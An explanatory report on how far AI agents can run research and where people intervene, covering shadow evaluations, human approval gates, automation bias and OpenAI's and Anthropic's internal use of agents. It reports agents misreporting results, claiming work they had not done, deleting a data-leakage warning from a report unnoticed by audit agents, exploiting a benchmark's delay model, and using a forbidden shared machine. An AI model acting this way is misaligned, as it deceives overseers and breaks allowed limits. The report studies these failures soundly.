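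A model's preference for its own drafts matters for any plan in which agents grade agents. A model that ranks its own draft above a better one won't learn much from seeing the better one. A laboratory that lets the model choose between them will keep the worse draft, so someone else has to compare them.

### Inventing and judging

Failures of invention and of judgement both lead to weak papers, but they call for different help. An agent fails at invention when it has no good idea left to try, and at judgement when it can't tell whether an idea deserves more work or a result is good enough to report.

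In the shadow evaluations, both reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. The agents ran short of good ideas later, when those hypotheses had failed and they needed a new way to look at the problem. Epoch found that models reuse existing ideas, which is the same kind of failure. This suggests that a person could act as a colleague who joins partway through and proposes something different. That person may not need much expertise, since Prolific's researcher got a far better recipe out of Claude by asking it to take stock.

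Some agents misjudged methods they already had. Fable 5.1 dropped the right method, and the personas agent abandoned two without testing them properly. A supervisor would not have needed to supply an idea, only to say that there was too little evidence to give up on a method. That calls for a decision gate when an agent discards an approach, as well as one at the end. The added gate would have to come early, because the detector agent had rejected all six of its approaches before the end of the first day.

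The detector run also shows how hard it is to tell the two failures apart. Nguyen wrote that in his experience the signals the agent tested don't work, so the agent was right to drop them but wrong to conclude that nothing else would work. A supervisor could have rejected that conclusion, but the agent would still have needed another idea. Some of the study's co-authors think the underlying cause is that agents lock into an early belief, while others think it is a lack of creativity.

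The AI referee in the same system showed some of the judgement the agents lacked. It objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not prove that no method exists, which is close to Nguyen's main complaint. But it listed such fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agent treated them all alike. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

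If the referee can recognise bad work, a simple rule that forces a restart after several rejections might replace part of the supervisor's job. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it can, because both papers were bad and a referee that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. An obvious next test would be to have it review the original authors' papers.

Other failures have little to do with either skill. A script can track a budget or count pages, but the reruns in Epoch's test need an auditor who reads the logs. The agents in those reruns judged their results correctly and then reported them misleadingly, so even a supervisor with excellent taste would be judging false evidence if they saw only the write-up.

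Research outside machine learning gives some support to the idea that judgement is the scarcer skill. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. They also note how quickly AI is solving very difficult open problems in mathematics. Agents that can solve such problems do not lack inventiveness in general. But an agent can confirm a mathematical idea with a proof, while it may learn very little from an experiment on a small dataset.

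### How far the results reach

Two papers are too few to show much about how often agents would succeed. The collaborators surveyed beforehand gave the agents a median 30 percent chance of at least a weak accept on a paper. If that were the true rate, and the two results were independent, both papers would fail 49 percent of the time. The logs are therefore more useful evidence than the grades. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the failures were consistent across five runs, including two pilots and a repeat with another model, but all five used the same two questions.

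Larger studies have had similar results. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at United States national laboratories contributed unpublished directions for follow-up work, along with conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The agents in the shadow evaluations may therefore have been unusually honest. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its helpers, which could explain some of the difference.

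The reviewers might also have favoured their own approach. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and Africa added a side comment, which he would have left out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A blind reviewer could not have made that comparison. However, his complaint about hand-picked traits also appeared in the AI referee's review, and that referee had never seen the original paper. The AI reviews were milder, mostly giving a "Weak Reject", so the human reviewers may have been right about the faults but too harsh in judging them.

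The people running the study had a stake too. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, two members of the core team, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will rapidly improve itself. They recruited collaborators who don't all share their views, published the reviews, and want people who disagree with them on the core team in future. They released full logs only for the personas run because the detector paper was not yet public.

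A more practical objection is that the scaffold held the model back. The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the detector run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. *Nature*'s news report, carried in Chinese by Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), includes the view that tighter controls on the agent would solve some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the run with more restarts failed in the same ways as the other. They also repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw most of the same failures.

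The Claude agents left more than half their money unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have prevented their failure. The repeat complicates that argument, because Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing when it settled on one. Sol did improve on the Claude agents by finding a real dataset whose contents had shifted.

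The objection that newer models may differ is harder to answer. Higher reasoning effort had already improved the literature review and the writing between the pilots and the final runs. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's gained none. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also reports fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it. Earlier models had similar weaknesses, with occasional exceptions. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an agent running GPT-5 was impatient and overconfident in weak hypotheses, and it beat the baseline in only one of 15 evaluations. Yet in a single run it surpassed the solution from a paper that a leading conference had highlighted.

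Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but had not published a rerun by early December 2026. They also acknowledge that AI progress may not depend on this kind of open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that explosive progress, at least, does depend on it. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If open-ended work takes up 20 percent of a project and agents do the rest a hundred times faster, the project takes 0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 100 = 0.208 of its former time. It goes only about five times faster, and people spend nearly all of the remaining time on the open-ended work.

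## Where people intervene in agent-run studies

In the shadow evaluations, people judged the research only after the agents had finished. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a setup that lets a person stop the work earlier.

### Three gates in social science

Their system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), carries out statistical studies of social questions. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes questions, criticises designs and writes the papers. Fixed programs prepare the data and calculate the estimates. A human investigator controls three decision gates:

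1. Research question: which of the proposed questions to study, before any estimates exist.
2. Identification strategy: whether the design can separate cause from coincidence, before the final estimates are visible.
3. Publication: whether to approve the finished study or withhold it.

The comparison system used the same model and the same prompts for the reasoning tasks both systems shared. But the model also wrote its own code for data and estimation, and nobody approved anything. Each system made 100 runs across four datasets, including UK Biobank's health data and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three experts judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the design supported a causal claim, and whether the text matched the results and cited real sources. A run failed if the study that went forward had a critical defect in any of these.

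By that definition, 72 percent of the unconstrained runs failed, compared with 16 percent of HLER's. The gap was widest on the Qing registers, where the failure rate fell from 88 to 16 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that constraints help most on data that rarely appeared in the model's training.

The definition of failure favours HLER, because a study that the investigator withheld counts as a contained failure rather than a failed run. Experts separately rated 35 percent of HLER's runs as lacking a credible design. At least 19 of those 35 runs did not count as failures, presumably because the investigator withheld them. Nobody could withhold a study in the comparison system, so every bad one counted. On credibility of design alone, the failure rate fell from 69 to 35 percent, about a twofold reduction compared with the fourfold reduction in the headline.

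The 16 percent figure matters to a journal that receives the approved studies, while the 35 percent figure matters more to a laboratory that hopes to learn something from each run. An investigator who withheld every study would have a failure rate of zero, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how many studies their investigator withheld or whether any of those were sound.

### How much the gates contributed

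A further 80 runs on two of the datasets separated the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code. The table gives the failure rate over 20 runs for each combination.

| | Human gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Gates reduced failures by 15 points where the code was fixed and by 25 where it was not. Fixed code reduced them by 25 points with gates and by 35 without. Averaging the two figures for each attributes 20 of the 50 points between the worst and best combinations to the gates and 30 to the fixed code.

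The two features overlap in the failures they prevent. Adding each one alone to the bare system gains 25 and 35 points, a total of 60, but adding both gains only 50. From the same results, Zhu and colleagues see signs that the features complement each other, because 50 points are lost when both are removed, more than the 15 and 25 (40 in total) lost by removing one at a time.

The evidence for the gates is also weaker than the paper's title implies. Across both kinds of code, 21 of 40 runs failed without gates and 13 of 40 failed with them, a difference that chance alone would produce about 12 percent of the time. For fixed code alone, that figure is about 1 percent. HLER also has AI approval agents at its gates, and the comparison system did not, so some of the gates' benefit may come from those agents rather than the human.

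It's not obvious how the fixed code helped. Errors in handling data were the main fault in only one failed run of each system, so the model's own code was apparently not the problem. The big reductions were in invented references and facts (from 21 runs to 3), text that contradicted the results (18 to 3) and questions that the data could not answer (17 to 4). Fixed programs may have given the model a definite set of numbers to describe, but the experiment did not trace the cause.

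One withheld study shows what a gate can add. The agents proposed to measure whether a rural health-insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban people before and after it began. This comparison is valid only if the two groups were following parallel trends beforehand, and the fixed code's test showed clearly that they were not. In early drafts, the model played the result down and tried to rescue the study with a narrower sample. The investigator refused to publish it. The code had already found the flaw, so she only had to reject the excuses for it. The test result was available at the identification stage, but the study still continued to the last gate.

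### Ten weeks of interventions

Counting failures in an experiment reveals little about what people do over a long project. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) recorded their own interventions while one agent ran about a hundred experiments over ten weeks. Most image-recognition networks use attention to compare regions of an image, but the agent had to design one that could compare only channels, the network's separate maps of features such as edges or textures. The agent kept changes that improved accuracy and reverted the rest.

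| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start | Wrote the brief, with the question, restrictions, budget and working procedure |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job |
| After phase 1 | Gave access to the literature, allowed changes to code, and required each idea to cite a source or declare that it had none |
| Before phase 2 | Set a harder dataset and a larger network, with advice to re-tune the training |
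| During phase 2 | Flagged a plateau and told the agent to put structural ideas ahead of new settings |
| During phase 2 | Required the agent to read the whole research log at the start of each session, and introduced a summary |
| Before phase 3 | Required bold ideas and a check of each one's novelty, and listed five example directions |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet, a much larger collection of images |
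| End | Stopped the programme |

In the last entry, Safdar and Saadeldin add that "no new research direction was prescribed". This applies only to the decision to stop, when there was no more research to direct. They call the list of five examples a "direction-shaping intervention", because the agent went on to try versions of all five. Only two ideas in phase 3 improved accuracy, and both used low-rank attention, which was on the list.

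The nudge at the plateau also affected what the agent tried, though it may not have helped. Its timing within phase 2 is not recorded, but the log shows an abrupt change of approach. Of the first 14 ideas listed for that phase, five changed the code and eight were good enough to keep. Of the remaining 17 ideas, 15 changed the code and only two were good enough to keep. If the nudge caused the switch, the agent obeyed promptly but the plateau continued, perhaps because the easy improvements had already been made.

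The memory rule addressed a more basic problem. The log had grown too long for the agent to use well. The agent wrote the summary itself and refreshed it periodically. Safdar and Saadeldin believe this made later proposals more coherent, but they did not measure the effect. Good memory could also mislead the agent when the problem changed. Dropping mixup, a technique that blends training images, raised accuracy by 0.68 points on the first dataset, but adding it raised accuracy by 0.77 points on the second. The agent carried the old settings over and retested them only after people told it to re-tune.

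People did more than the nine entries show. Safdar and Saadeldin also spent one to two hours a day during active phases watching for failures and getting the agent working again. That would total 70 to 140 hours if every day of the ten weeks was active. The record also leaves out a script they installed after the agent twice tried to train a network on the shared login computer. As they say, the agent chose nearly all the individual experiments, but it worked under instructions that people rewrote whenever its behaviour drifted.

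### What scientists want to keep

Safdar and Saadeldin chose their own interventions, and other scientists might choose others. In November 2026 Ai2, an institute that develops AI models and scientific tools, published interviews with 17 researchers from the natural, applied and social sciences in *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Ai2 grouped the researchers' conditions for trusting an agent under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

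Several of the researchers verify AI answers against the original publications. They worry about confident summaries with small errors, and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured idea. The final answer can't show whether studies were selected this way, so Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. They asked for safeguards, including stronger protection for data about study participants. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about giving an AI somebody else's unpublished work.

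The scientists agreed less about which tasks to keep for themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist refused to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was willing to automate routine descriptions of methods and results. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to pass on to students. That choice affects future oversight, because a trainee who leaves the practice to an agent may never learn to check an agent's work. Google DeepMind says AI models lack the tacit knowledge that people build over years of practice and failure.

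The study can't show how common these views are because it covered only 17 people from a network Ai2 already knew, and Ai2 calls it exploratory. To address the problems participants described, Ai2 proposes tests that scientists would help design, such as whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence. Scientists would then help decide how agents are scored as well as check their work, but nobody has built the tests yet.

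### Five roles, by the choice they control

Computer scientists at EPFL in Switzerland reached a similar division of work after letting an agent do research in their own specialty. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to invent a consensus protocol, a set of rules by which computers in different places agree on the order of commands even if some fail. In about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199, the agent produced a protocol with an average delay 12 percent lower than that of the fastest alternatives on write-heavy workloads and 33 percent lower on read-heavy ones.

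Burgelin and colleagues conclude that researchers remain responsible for defining meaningful problems and turning them into explicit objectives, testing and reviewing what agents produce, and proposing ideas that lead beyond the current search. In practice, researchers also set limits and intervened during runs. The table sorts what people did in the three projects by the choice each role controls.

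| Role | Zhu and colleagues | Safdar and Saadeldin | Burgelin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Chose among the agents' questions | Wrote the brief | Chose the problem and the kinds of failure to survive |
| Approving the score | Approved the design before seeing final estimates | Chose each phase's dataset | Set the performance objectives and test conditions |
| Redirecting | No separate role | Nudge, new tools, list of examples | Inspected runs in progress to steer them early |
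| Checking claims | Reviewed the finished study | Reviewed the log, but skipped a final validation | Reviewed results, proofs and the test environment |
| Stopping | Withheld studies | Ended the programme | Set a search budget |

People who set the research question can have very different amounts of control. HLER's investigator only chooses among questions the agents offer, much like someone who reviews Fujimura's candidates without having written the sentence behind them. Safdar and Saadeldin devised their question themselves. *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* argues from values that people should have this role, since what they choose to study reflects human priorities and needs. That is a good argument for letting people decide between studying cancer and climate, but it has little bearing on narrower choices, such as whether a network should compare channels or regions.

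Approving a score involves checking how the benchmark produces it, as well as how it is defined. Burgelin's agent was supposed to reduce delay, and one of its designs sent every request twice over separate connections. The simulated network gave each copy an independent random delay. If such a delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 milliseconds, one copy takes 5 milliseconds on average, but the faster of two takes only 3.3. The gain came from how the benchmark modelled delays, so the team removed the mechanism before the final evaluation. A held-out test might have missed this problem, because new simulated networks can be built on the same assumption.

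Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) says the harder problem is building systems that scientists can steer as new evidence arrives. If that is right, redirecting is the role that tools support least. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, people redirected the agent mainly by rewriting a document.

People need to check an agent's work even when it includes a formal proof. Burgelin's agent had to prove its protocol safe in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Lean checks that the proof fits the written specification, but a person must confirm that the specification describes the protocol and the program that runs it. For ordinary experiments, a reviewer depends on records of what the agent tried and why it selected one result. In the systems covered by the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, such records are more limited than the evidence that agents complete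 their tasks.

Agents can already stop some work themselves. In the consensus project, the agent dropped ten of its 20 ideas before building them, in one case after measuring that the greatest possible saving was below a fixed threshold. Ending a whole line of work seems harder. Near the end of phase 3, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on its next turn it proposed another variation of the same design. People ended that programme, but they also decided against a longer training run that would have tested the final design, whose advantage was only 0.26 points.

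### When approval becomes a formality

All five roles assume that the person pays attention, but agents can produce work faster than anyone can read it. An HLER run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs about a dollar. Someone supervising ten at once would face up to 30 decisions in that time, which could leave less than a minute for each. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long their investigators spent at a gate or whether two investigators would have made the same decision, so the experiment can't show how well the gates would work under that time pressure.

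Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, gives reason to expect problems when people oversee agents. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a monitoring task with an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse than people without it. They missed events the aid failed to mention, and followed its advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

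Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80 to 20 percent. The radiologists could see the whole image, whereas an investigator at an approval checkpoint often has only the agent's own account of its work.

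HLER's gates guard against one kind of bias: the investigator can't see the results, so she can't choose a design because she likes what it finds. But she still reads the agent's proposal before forming her own view, as the radiologists did with the suggestions. She could write down what would make the design invalid before opening the proposal, though this would take longer.

Zhu and colleagues also have a mathematical model of how to divide attention, and it shows where the difficulty comes from. A researcher has one unit of attention, and spends a share λ at a gate and the rest on general oversight. The best share is

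λ = (1 ÷ a) × ln(χ × n × a ÷ z)

where n is the number of candidates the agent generates, a and z measure how productive attention is at the gate and in general oversight, and χ describes how tightly the candidates' quality clusters. Take a and z as 5 and χ as 2. With five candidates, the best share is 0.46, and with 50 it is 0.92. At 75 the formula asks for slightly more attention than the researcher has. The model also allows for the opposite case, in which there are so few candidates, or gates are so unproductive, that the best share is zero. Zhu and colleagues did not measure any of these quantities. They also treat each minute of attention as equally good, which is doubtful for someone at the thirtieth decision of the half-hour.

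How scientists oversee AI in practice is only partly known. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about one-third of their requests. They did so more often when the request needed more expertise, which suggests that they ration their attention sensibly. They could have checked the other answers outside ChatGPT, so they didn't necessarily accept the remaining two-thirds unread. The study comes from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, and covers conversations in which a person sees every answer, so it may overestimate how much attention people give to an agent's overnight run.

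One response is to use more AI for the checking. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system whose audit agents answer scientists' questions about the code, explain the project's strategy and reproduce results. The auditors also examined claims from other agents, including a coding agent that had removed from its report a warning that it had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the removal. A person might have missed it too, because the final report contained no sign of it.

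Another response is to check the work earlier or give the checks to someone with time to do them. *Position* (2026) calls review at the end of the process inadequate and recommends earlier audits of logs and code, provided the audits account for the mental load that AI's speed and scale place on people. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is clearly responsible for an agent's errors. The essay suggests hiring AI-validation specialists and strictly limiting the automation of decisions about funding and publication.

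Naming an approver does not close that gap if she doesn't understand the work she approved. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) says scientists have a duty to oversee their agents carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the work from other scientists and the public. A laboratory could use the duty to answer questions as a test of careful oversight, by picking a few approved studies at random and asking the approver to defend them without the agent's help. If she can't, the laboratory has too many studies for its approvers.

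### AI in the loop of human-led work

Mohammad Hosseini, of Northwestern University's medical school, argued in Newsday in June 2026 that science does not need autonomous tools, and that putting humans in the loop treats them as an "add-on". He would have people carry out the research, with "AI in the loop" to verify and strengthen it. He also doubts that autonomy saves money, because many estimates leave out the cost of human oversight and of repeating work that goes wrong.

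The consensus project is a good example of what he wants. While writing formal specifications of protocols that people had designed, the agent found four safety flaws that apparently nobody had reported. In a protocol called Bodega, an optional speed-up lets one user read a newly written value and a later user find nothing there. A person can follow a counterexample like this step by step, which takes far less attention than judging a new protocol from scratch.

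But the same project produced the faster protocol. Under Hosseini's plan, people would have had to design that protocol themselves. AI critics can also waste a scientist's attention. The referee in the shadow evaluations might have done this by mixing fatal flaws with minor ones.

Even when people lead the work, they may not choose its direction. In Liao and colleagues' study, scientists who were still exploring often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically brought the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it, much as Hosseini would like.

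## OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents do much of the research work

The academic scientists in OpenAI's study see every answer ChatGPT gives them, whereas OpenAI's own researchers often leave several agents running at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both use agents to develop their next models, and in 2026 each published an account of how it divides the work between people and agents. Both companies say that people still choose the research goals, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from the companies themselves.

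### OpenAI's research intern

*Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, a person still chooses the task. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, says this future system could set its own research questions. If he is right, moving from intern to researcher would change who chooses the question as well as how much work the agent can do.

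By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this comes to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. The figure measures running time, although Kahn reports it as more than three days of research output. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends them solving a hard problem.

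Use also varies widely between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model time a day at OpenAI's public prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

### Six phases of AI research

OpenAI studied what the agents were doing by sorting the text they produced with a scheme from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET catalogues about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, but its tasks for computer scientists are too broad to show which parts of AI research agents have taken over, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in six phases. The last column of the table below relates each phase to the four choices involved in setting a research goal.

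| Phase | Work it covers | Choice it mostly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | The question, and the verdict on whether to go on |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The method, and often the score |
| Build | Code and datasets | The method |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | The method |
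| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | The verdict |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | None directly |

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At 3, the agent does large parts of the task but a person makes the decisions. At 4, it does most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI used finer divisions for tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about them.

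OpenAI found that agents' output grew in every category between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have grown notably since then. High-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of what agents wrote.

That finding is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because a decision takes few words. In Fujimura's system, the agent alone chose the research question but spent far less time on that than on the first draft, so planning would be a small share of the output there too. Agents can also influence a decision through text that belongs to another phase. An agent that analyses ten results and recommends three has narrowed the choice before anyone at the company starts to plan. A record of who first proposed each project and how often people rejected an agent's recommendation would be more informative than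 a token count.

OpenAI has better evidence that people still steer the work once it has begun. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figures leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which probably removes much of the open-ended work. An intervention might also be anything from correcting a mistake to changing the goal, and only a change of goal sets a direction for the research.

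### A pause, and where the computing power went

OpenAI says that people also decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. They paused some work in July 2026 after a security incident involving the company's agents. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, on its latest models intended for deployment. Other work resumed under stricter controls, and some stayed on hold for longer.

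A second restriction shows that such a decision may do little to slow research as a whole. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the total computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

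The restriction achieved OpenAI's aim of making work on one model safer, but it didn't determine what the freed machines would be used for instead. Researchers found other uses for them, and OpenAI concludes that any discussion of slowing AI down should also cover where restricted computing power goes.

### Anthropic's gap in choosing goals

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes three levels of responsibility at the company. New employees get tasks, such as fixing a broken button. More experienced employees get goals, such as finding out why a network slows down, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on.

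Claude has improved a lot at the first two levels. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude judged whether it had succeeded. Claude does best when people set both the goal and the way results are scored. In one test, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing the original checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

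On the third level, Anthropic says that "large performance gaps persist" in both engineering and research. People still supply the goal, though they no longer have to supply the method. Anthropic gives no figure for how well Claude chooses problems, so it is hard to tell how large that gap is or how fast it is closing. Its closest measure is a test of smaller decisions.

### The next-step test

Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The test then had four steps:

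1. Find a moment where the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course before it recovered.
2. Show a model only the work from before that moment.
3. Ask the model what it would do next.
4. Have a separate Claude, which can see how the session turned out, judge whether the model or the researcher chose the better step.

Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026, a gain of about 17 moments. If the two results came from separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time.

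Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64 percent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20 percent of the time.

Together the two sets give a rough idea of how a model might do overall. Suppose that a share q of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are good. The model's suggestion then wins in

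0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of cases. If one decision in five is a detour, the model wins 29 percent of the time. It wins half the time only if q is about 0.68, meaning that the researcher goes astray on two decisions out of three. Real decisions also include many that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the 20 percent covers several models, so this is only a sketch. Still, it suggests that a researcher who always took the model's advice would have done worse on balance.

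The judge's hindsight affects both results. The judge had information about how the researcher's step turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. This probably raised the figure for detours, where the researcher's step had failed, and lowered the figure for good moments, where it had succeeded. A fairer test would have agents carry out both steps from the same starting point and compare what they found, though this would take far more resources.

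The judge might also have been biased toward suggestions from other Claude models, and Anthropic added the 127 good moments partly to check for that. A judge that always chose Claude's suggestions would have chosen them there too. The check can't exclude a mild bias, which would matter for a result as close to even as 51 percent. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more trustworthy than either figure, if the same judge graded both models.

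The test is therefore evidence of progress on small decisions within an investigation. A researcher had already chosen the problem in every session. Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a series of such decisions, so a model that makes them well may eventually be able to run an investigation alone. But a series of reasonable steps can also lead an agent away from its question, as in Wang and colleagues' example of research goal drift.

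### The arithmetic of a narrowing role

Anthropic estimates that direction-setting is a "single-digit fraction" of the work. Suppose a project used to take a researcher 100 hours, 5 of them spent on setting the direction, and agents now do the other 95 hours' work 20 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (d + (1 − d) ÷ s)

where d is the share of direction-setting and s is the speed-up of everything else. With d = 0.05 and s = 20, the project takes 5 + 4.75 = 9.75 hours. It goes about ten times faster, and direction-setting takes half of the remaining time.

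| Speed-up of the other work | Hours per project | Overall speed-up | Share of time spent on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 times | 24 | 4.2 | 21% |
| 20 times | 9.75 | 10.3 | 51% |
| 100 times | 5.95 | 16.8 | 84% |
| Unlimited | 5 | 20 | 100% |

As long as a person spends five hours on the project, it can't go more than 20 times faster, however fast the agents become. This gives researchers a reason to cut those hours. With agents that are 20 times faster, a researcher who wanted the whole project to go 20 times faster would have to spend only 15 minutes setting its direction. She might do that by accepting whatever the agent proposes.

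She could also direct one project while agents work on another. In principle she could then finish 20 projects in 100 hours, but she would spend all her time setting directions. Each project may also come to need more than five hours of direction. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with capable models, now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, and choosing carefully among more options takes longer.

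Checking the work slows the project further. If people spend another 5 of the original 100 hours on review, and review doesn't get faster, the project takes 14.5 hours and the overall speed-up drops from 10.3 to 6.9. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure overstates productivity because it counts lines regardless of quality, but reviewers still have to read those lines.

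Claude therefore now does part of the review, reading every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic estimated in retrospect that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. People had missed all of those bugs, so Claude's review is a useful addition to human review, but it would be a poor replacement because it would have missed the other two-thirds.

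### What a doubled pace implies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate of Anthropic's overall speed. A small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

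Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace may require a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to do so two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
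2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, progress grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times. Such self-estimates may be too high. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was four times as much output, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

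If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup is right, Amdahl's law implies that the work people still do at their old pace made up at most a tenth of the original total. A larger share would keep the overall speedup below ten. This limit is consistent with Anthropic's single-digit percentage for direction-setting. But Claude may also have sped up direction-setting, by suggesting ideas and narrowing the options. In that case, people may be doing less of the deciding than the company's account implies.

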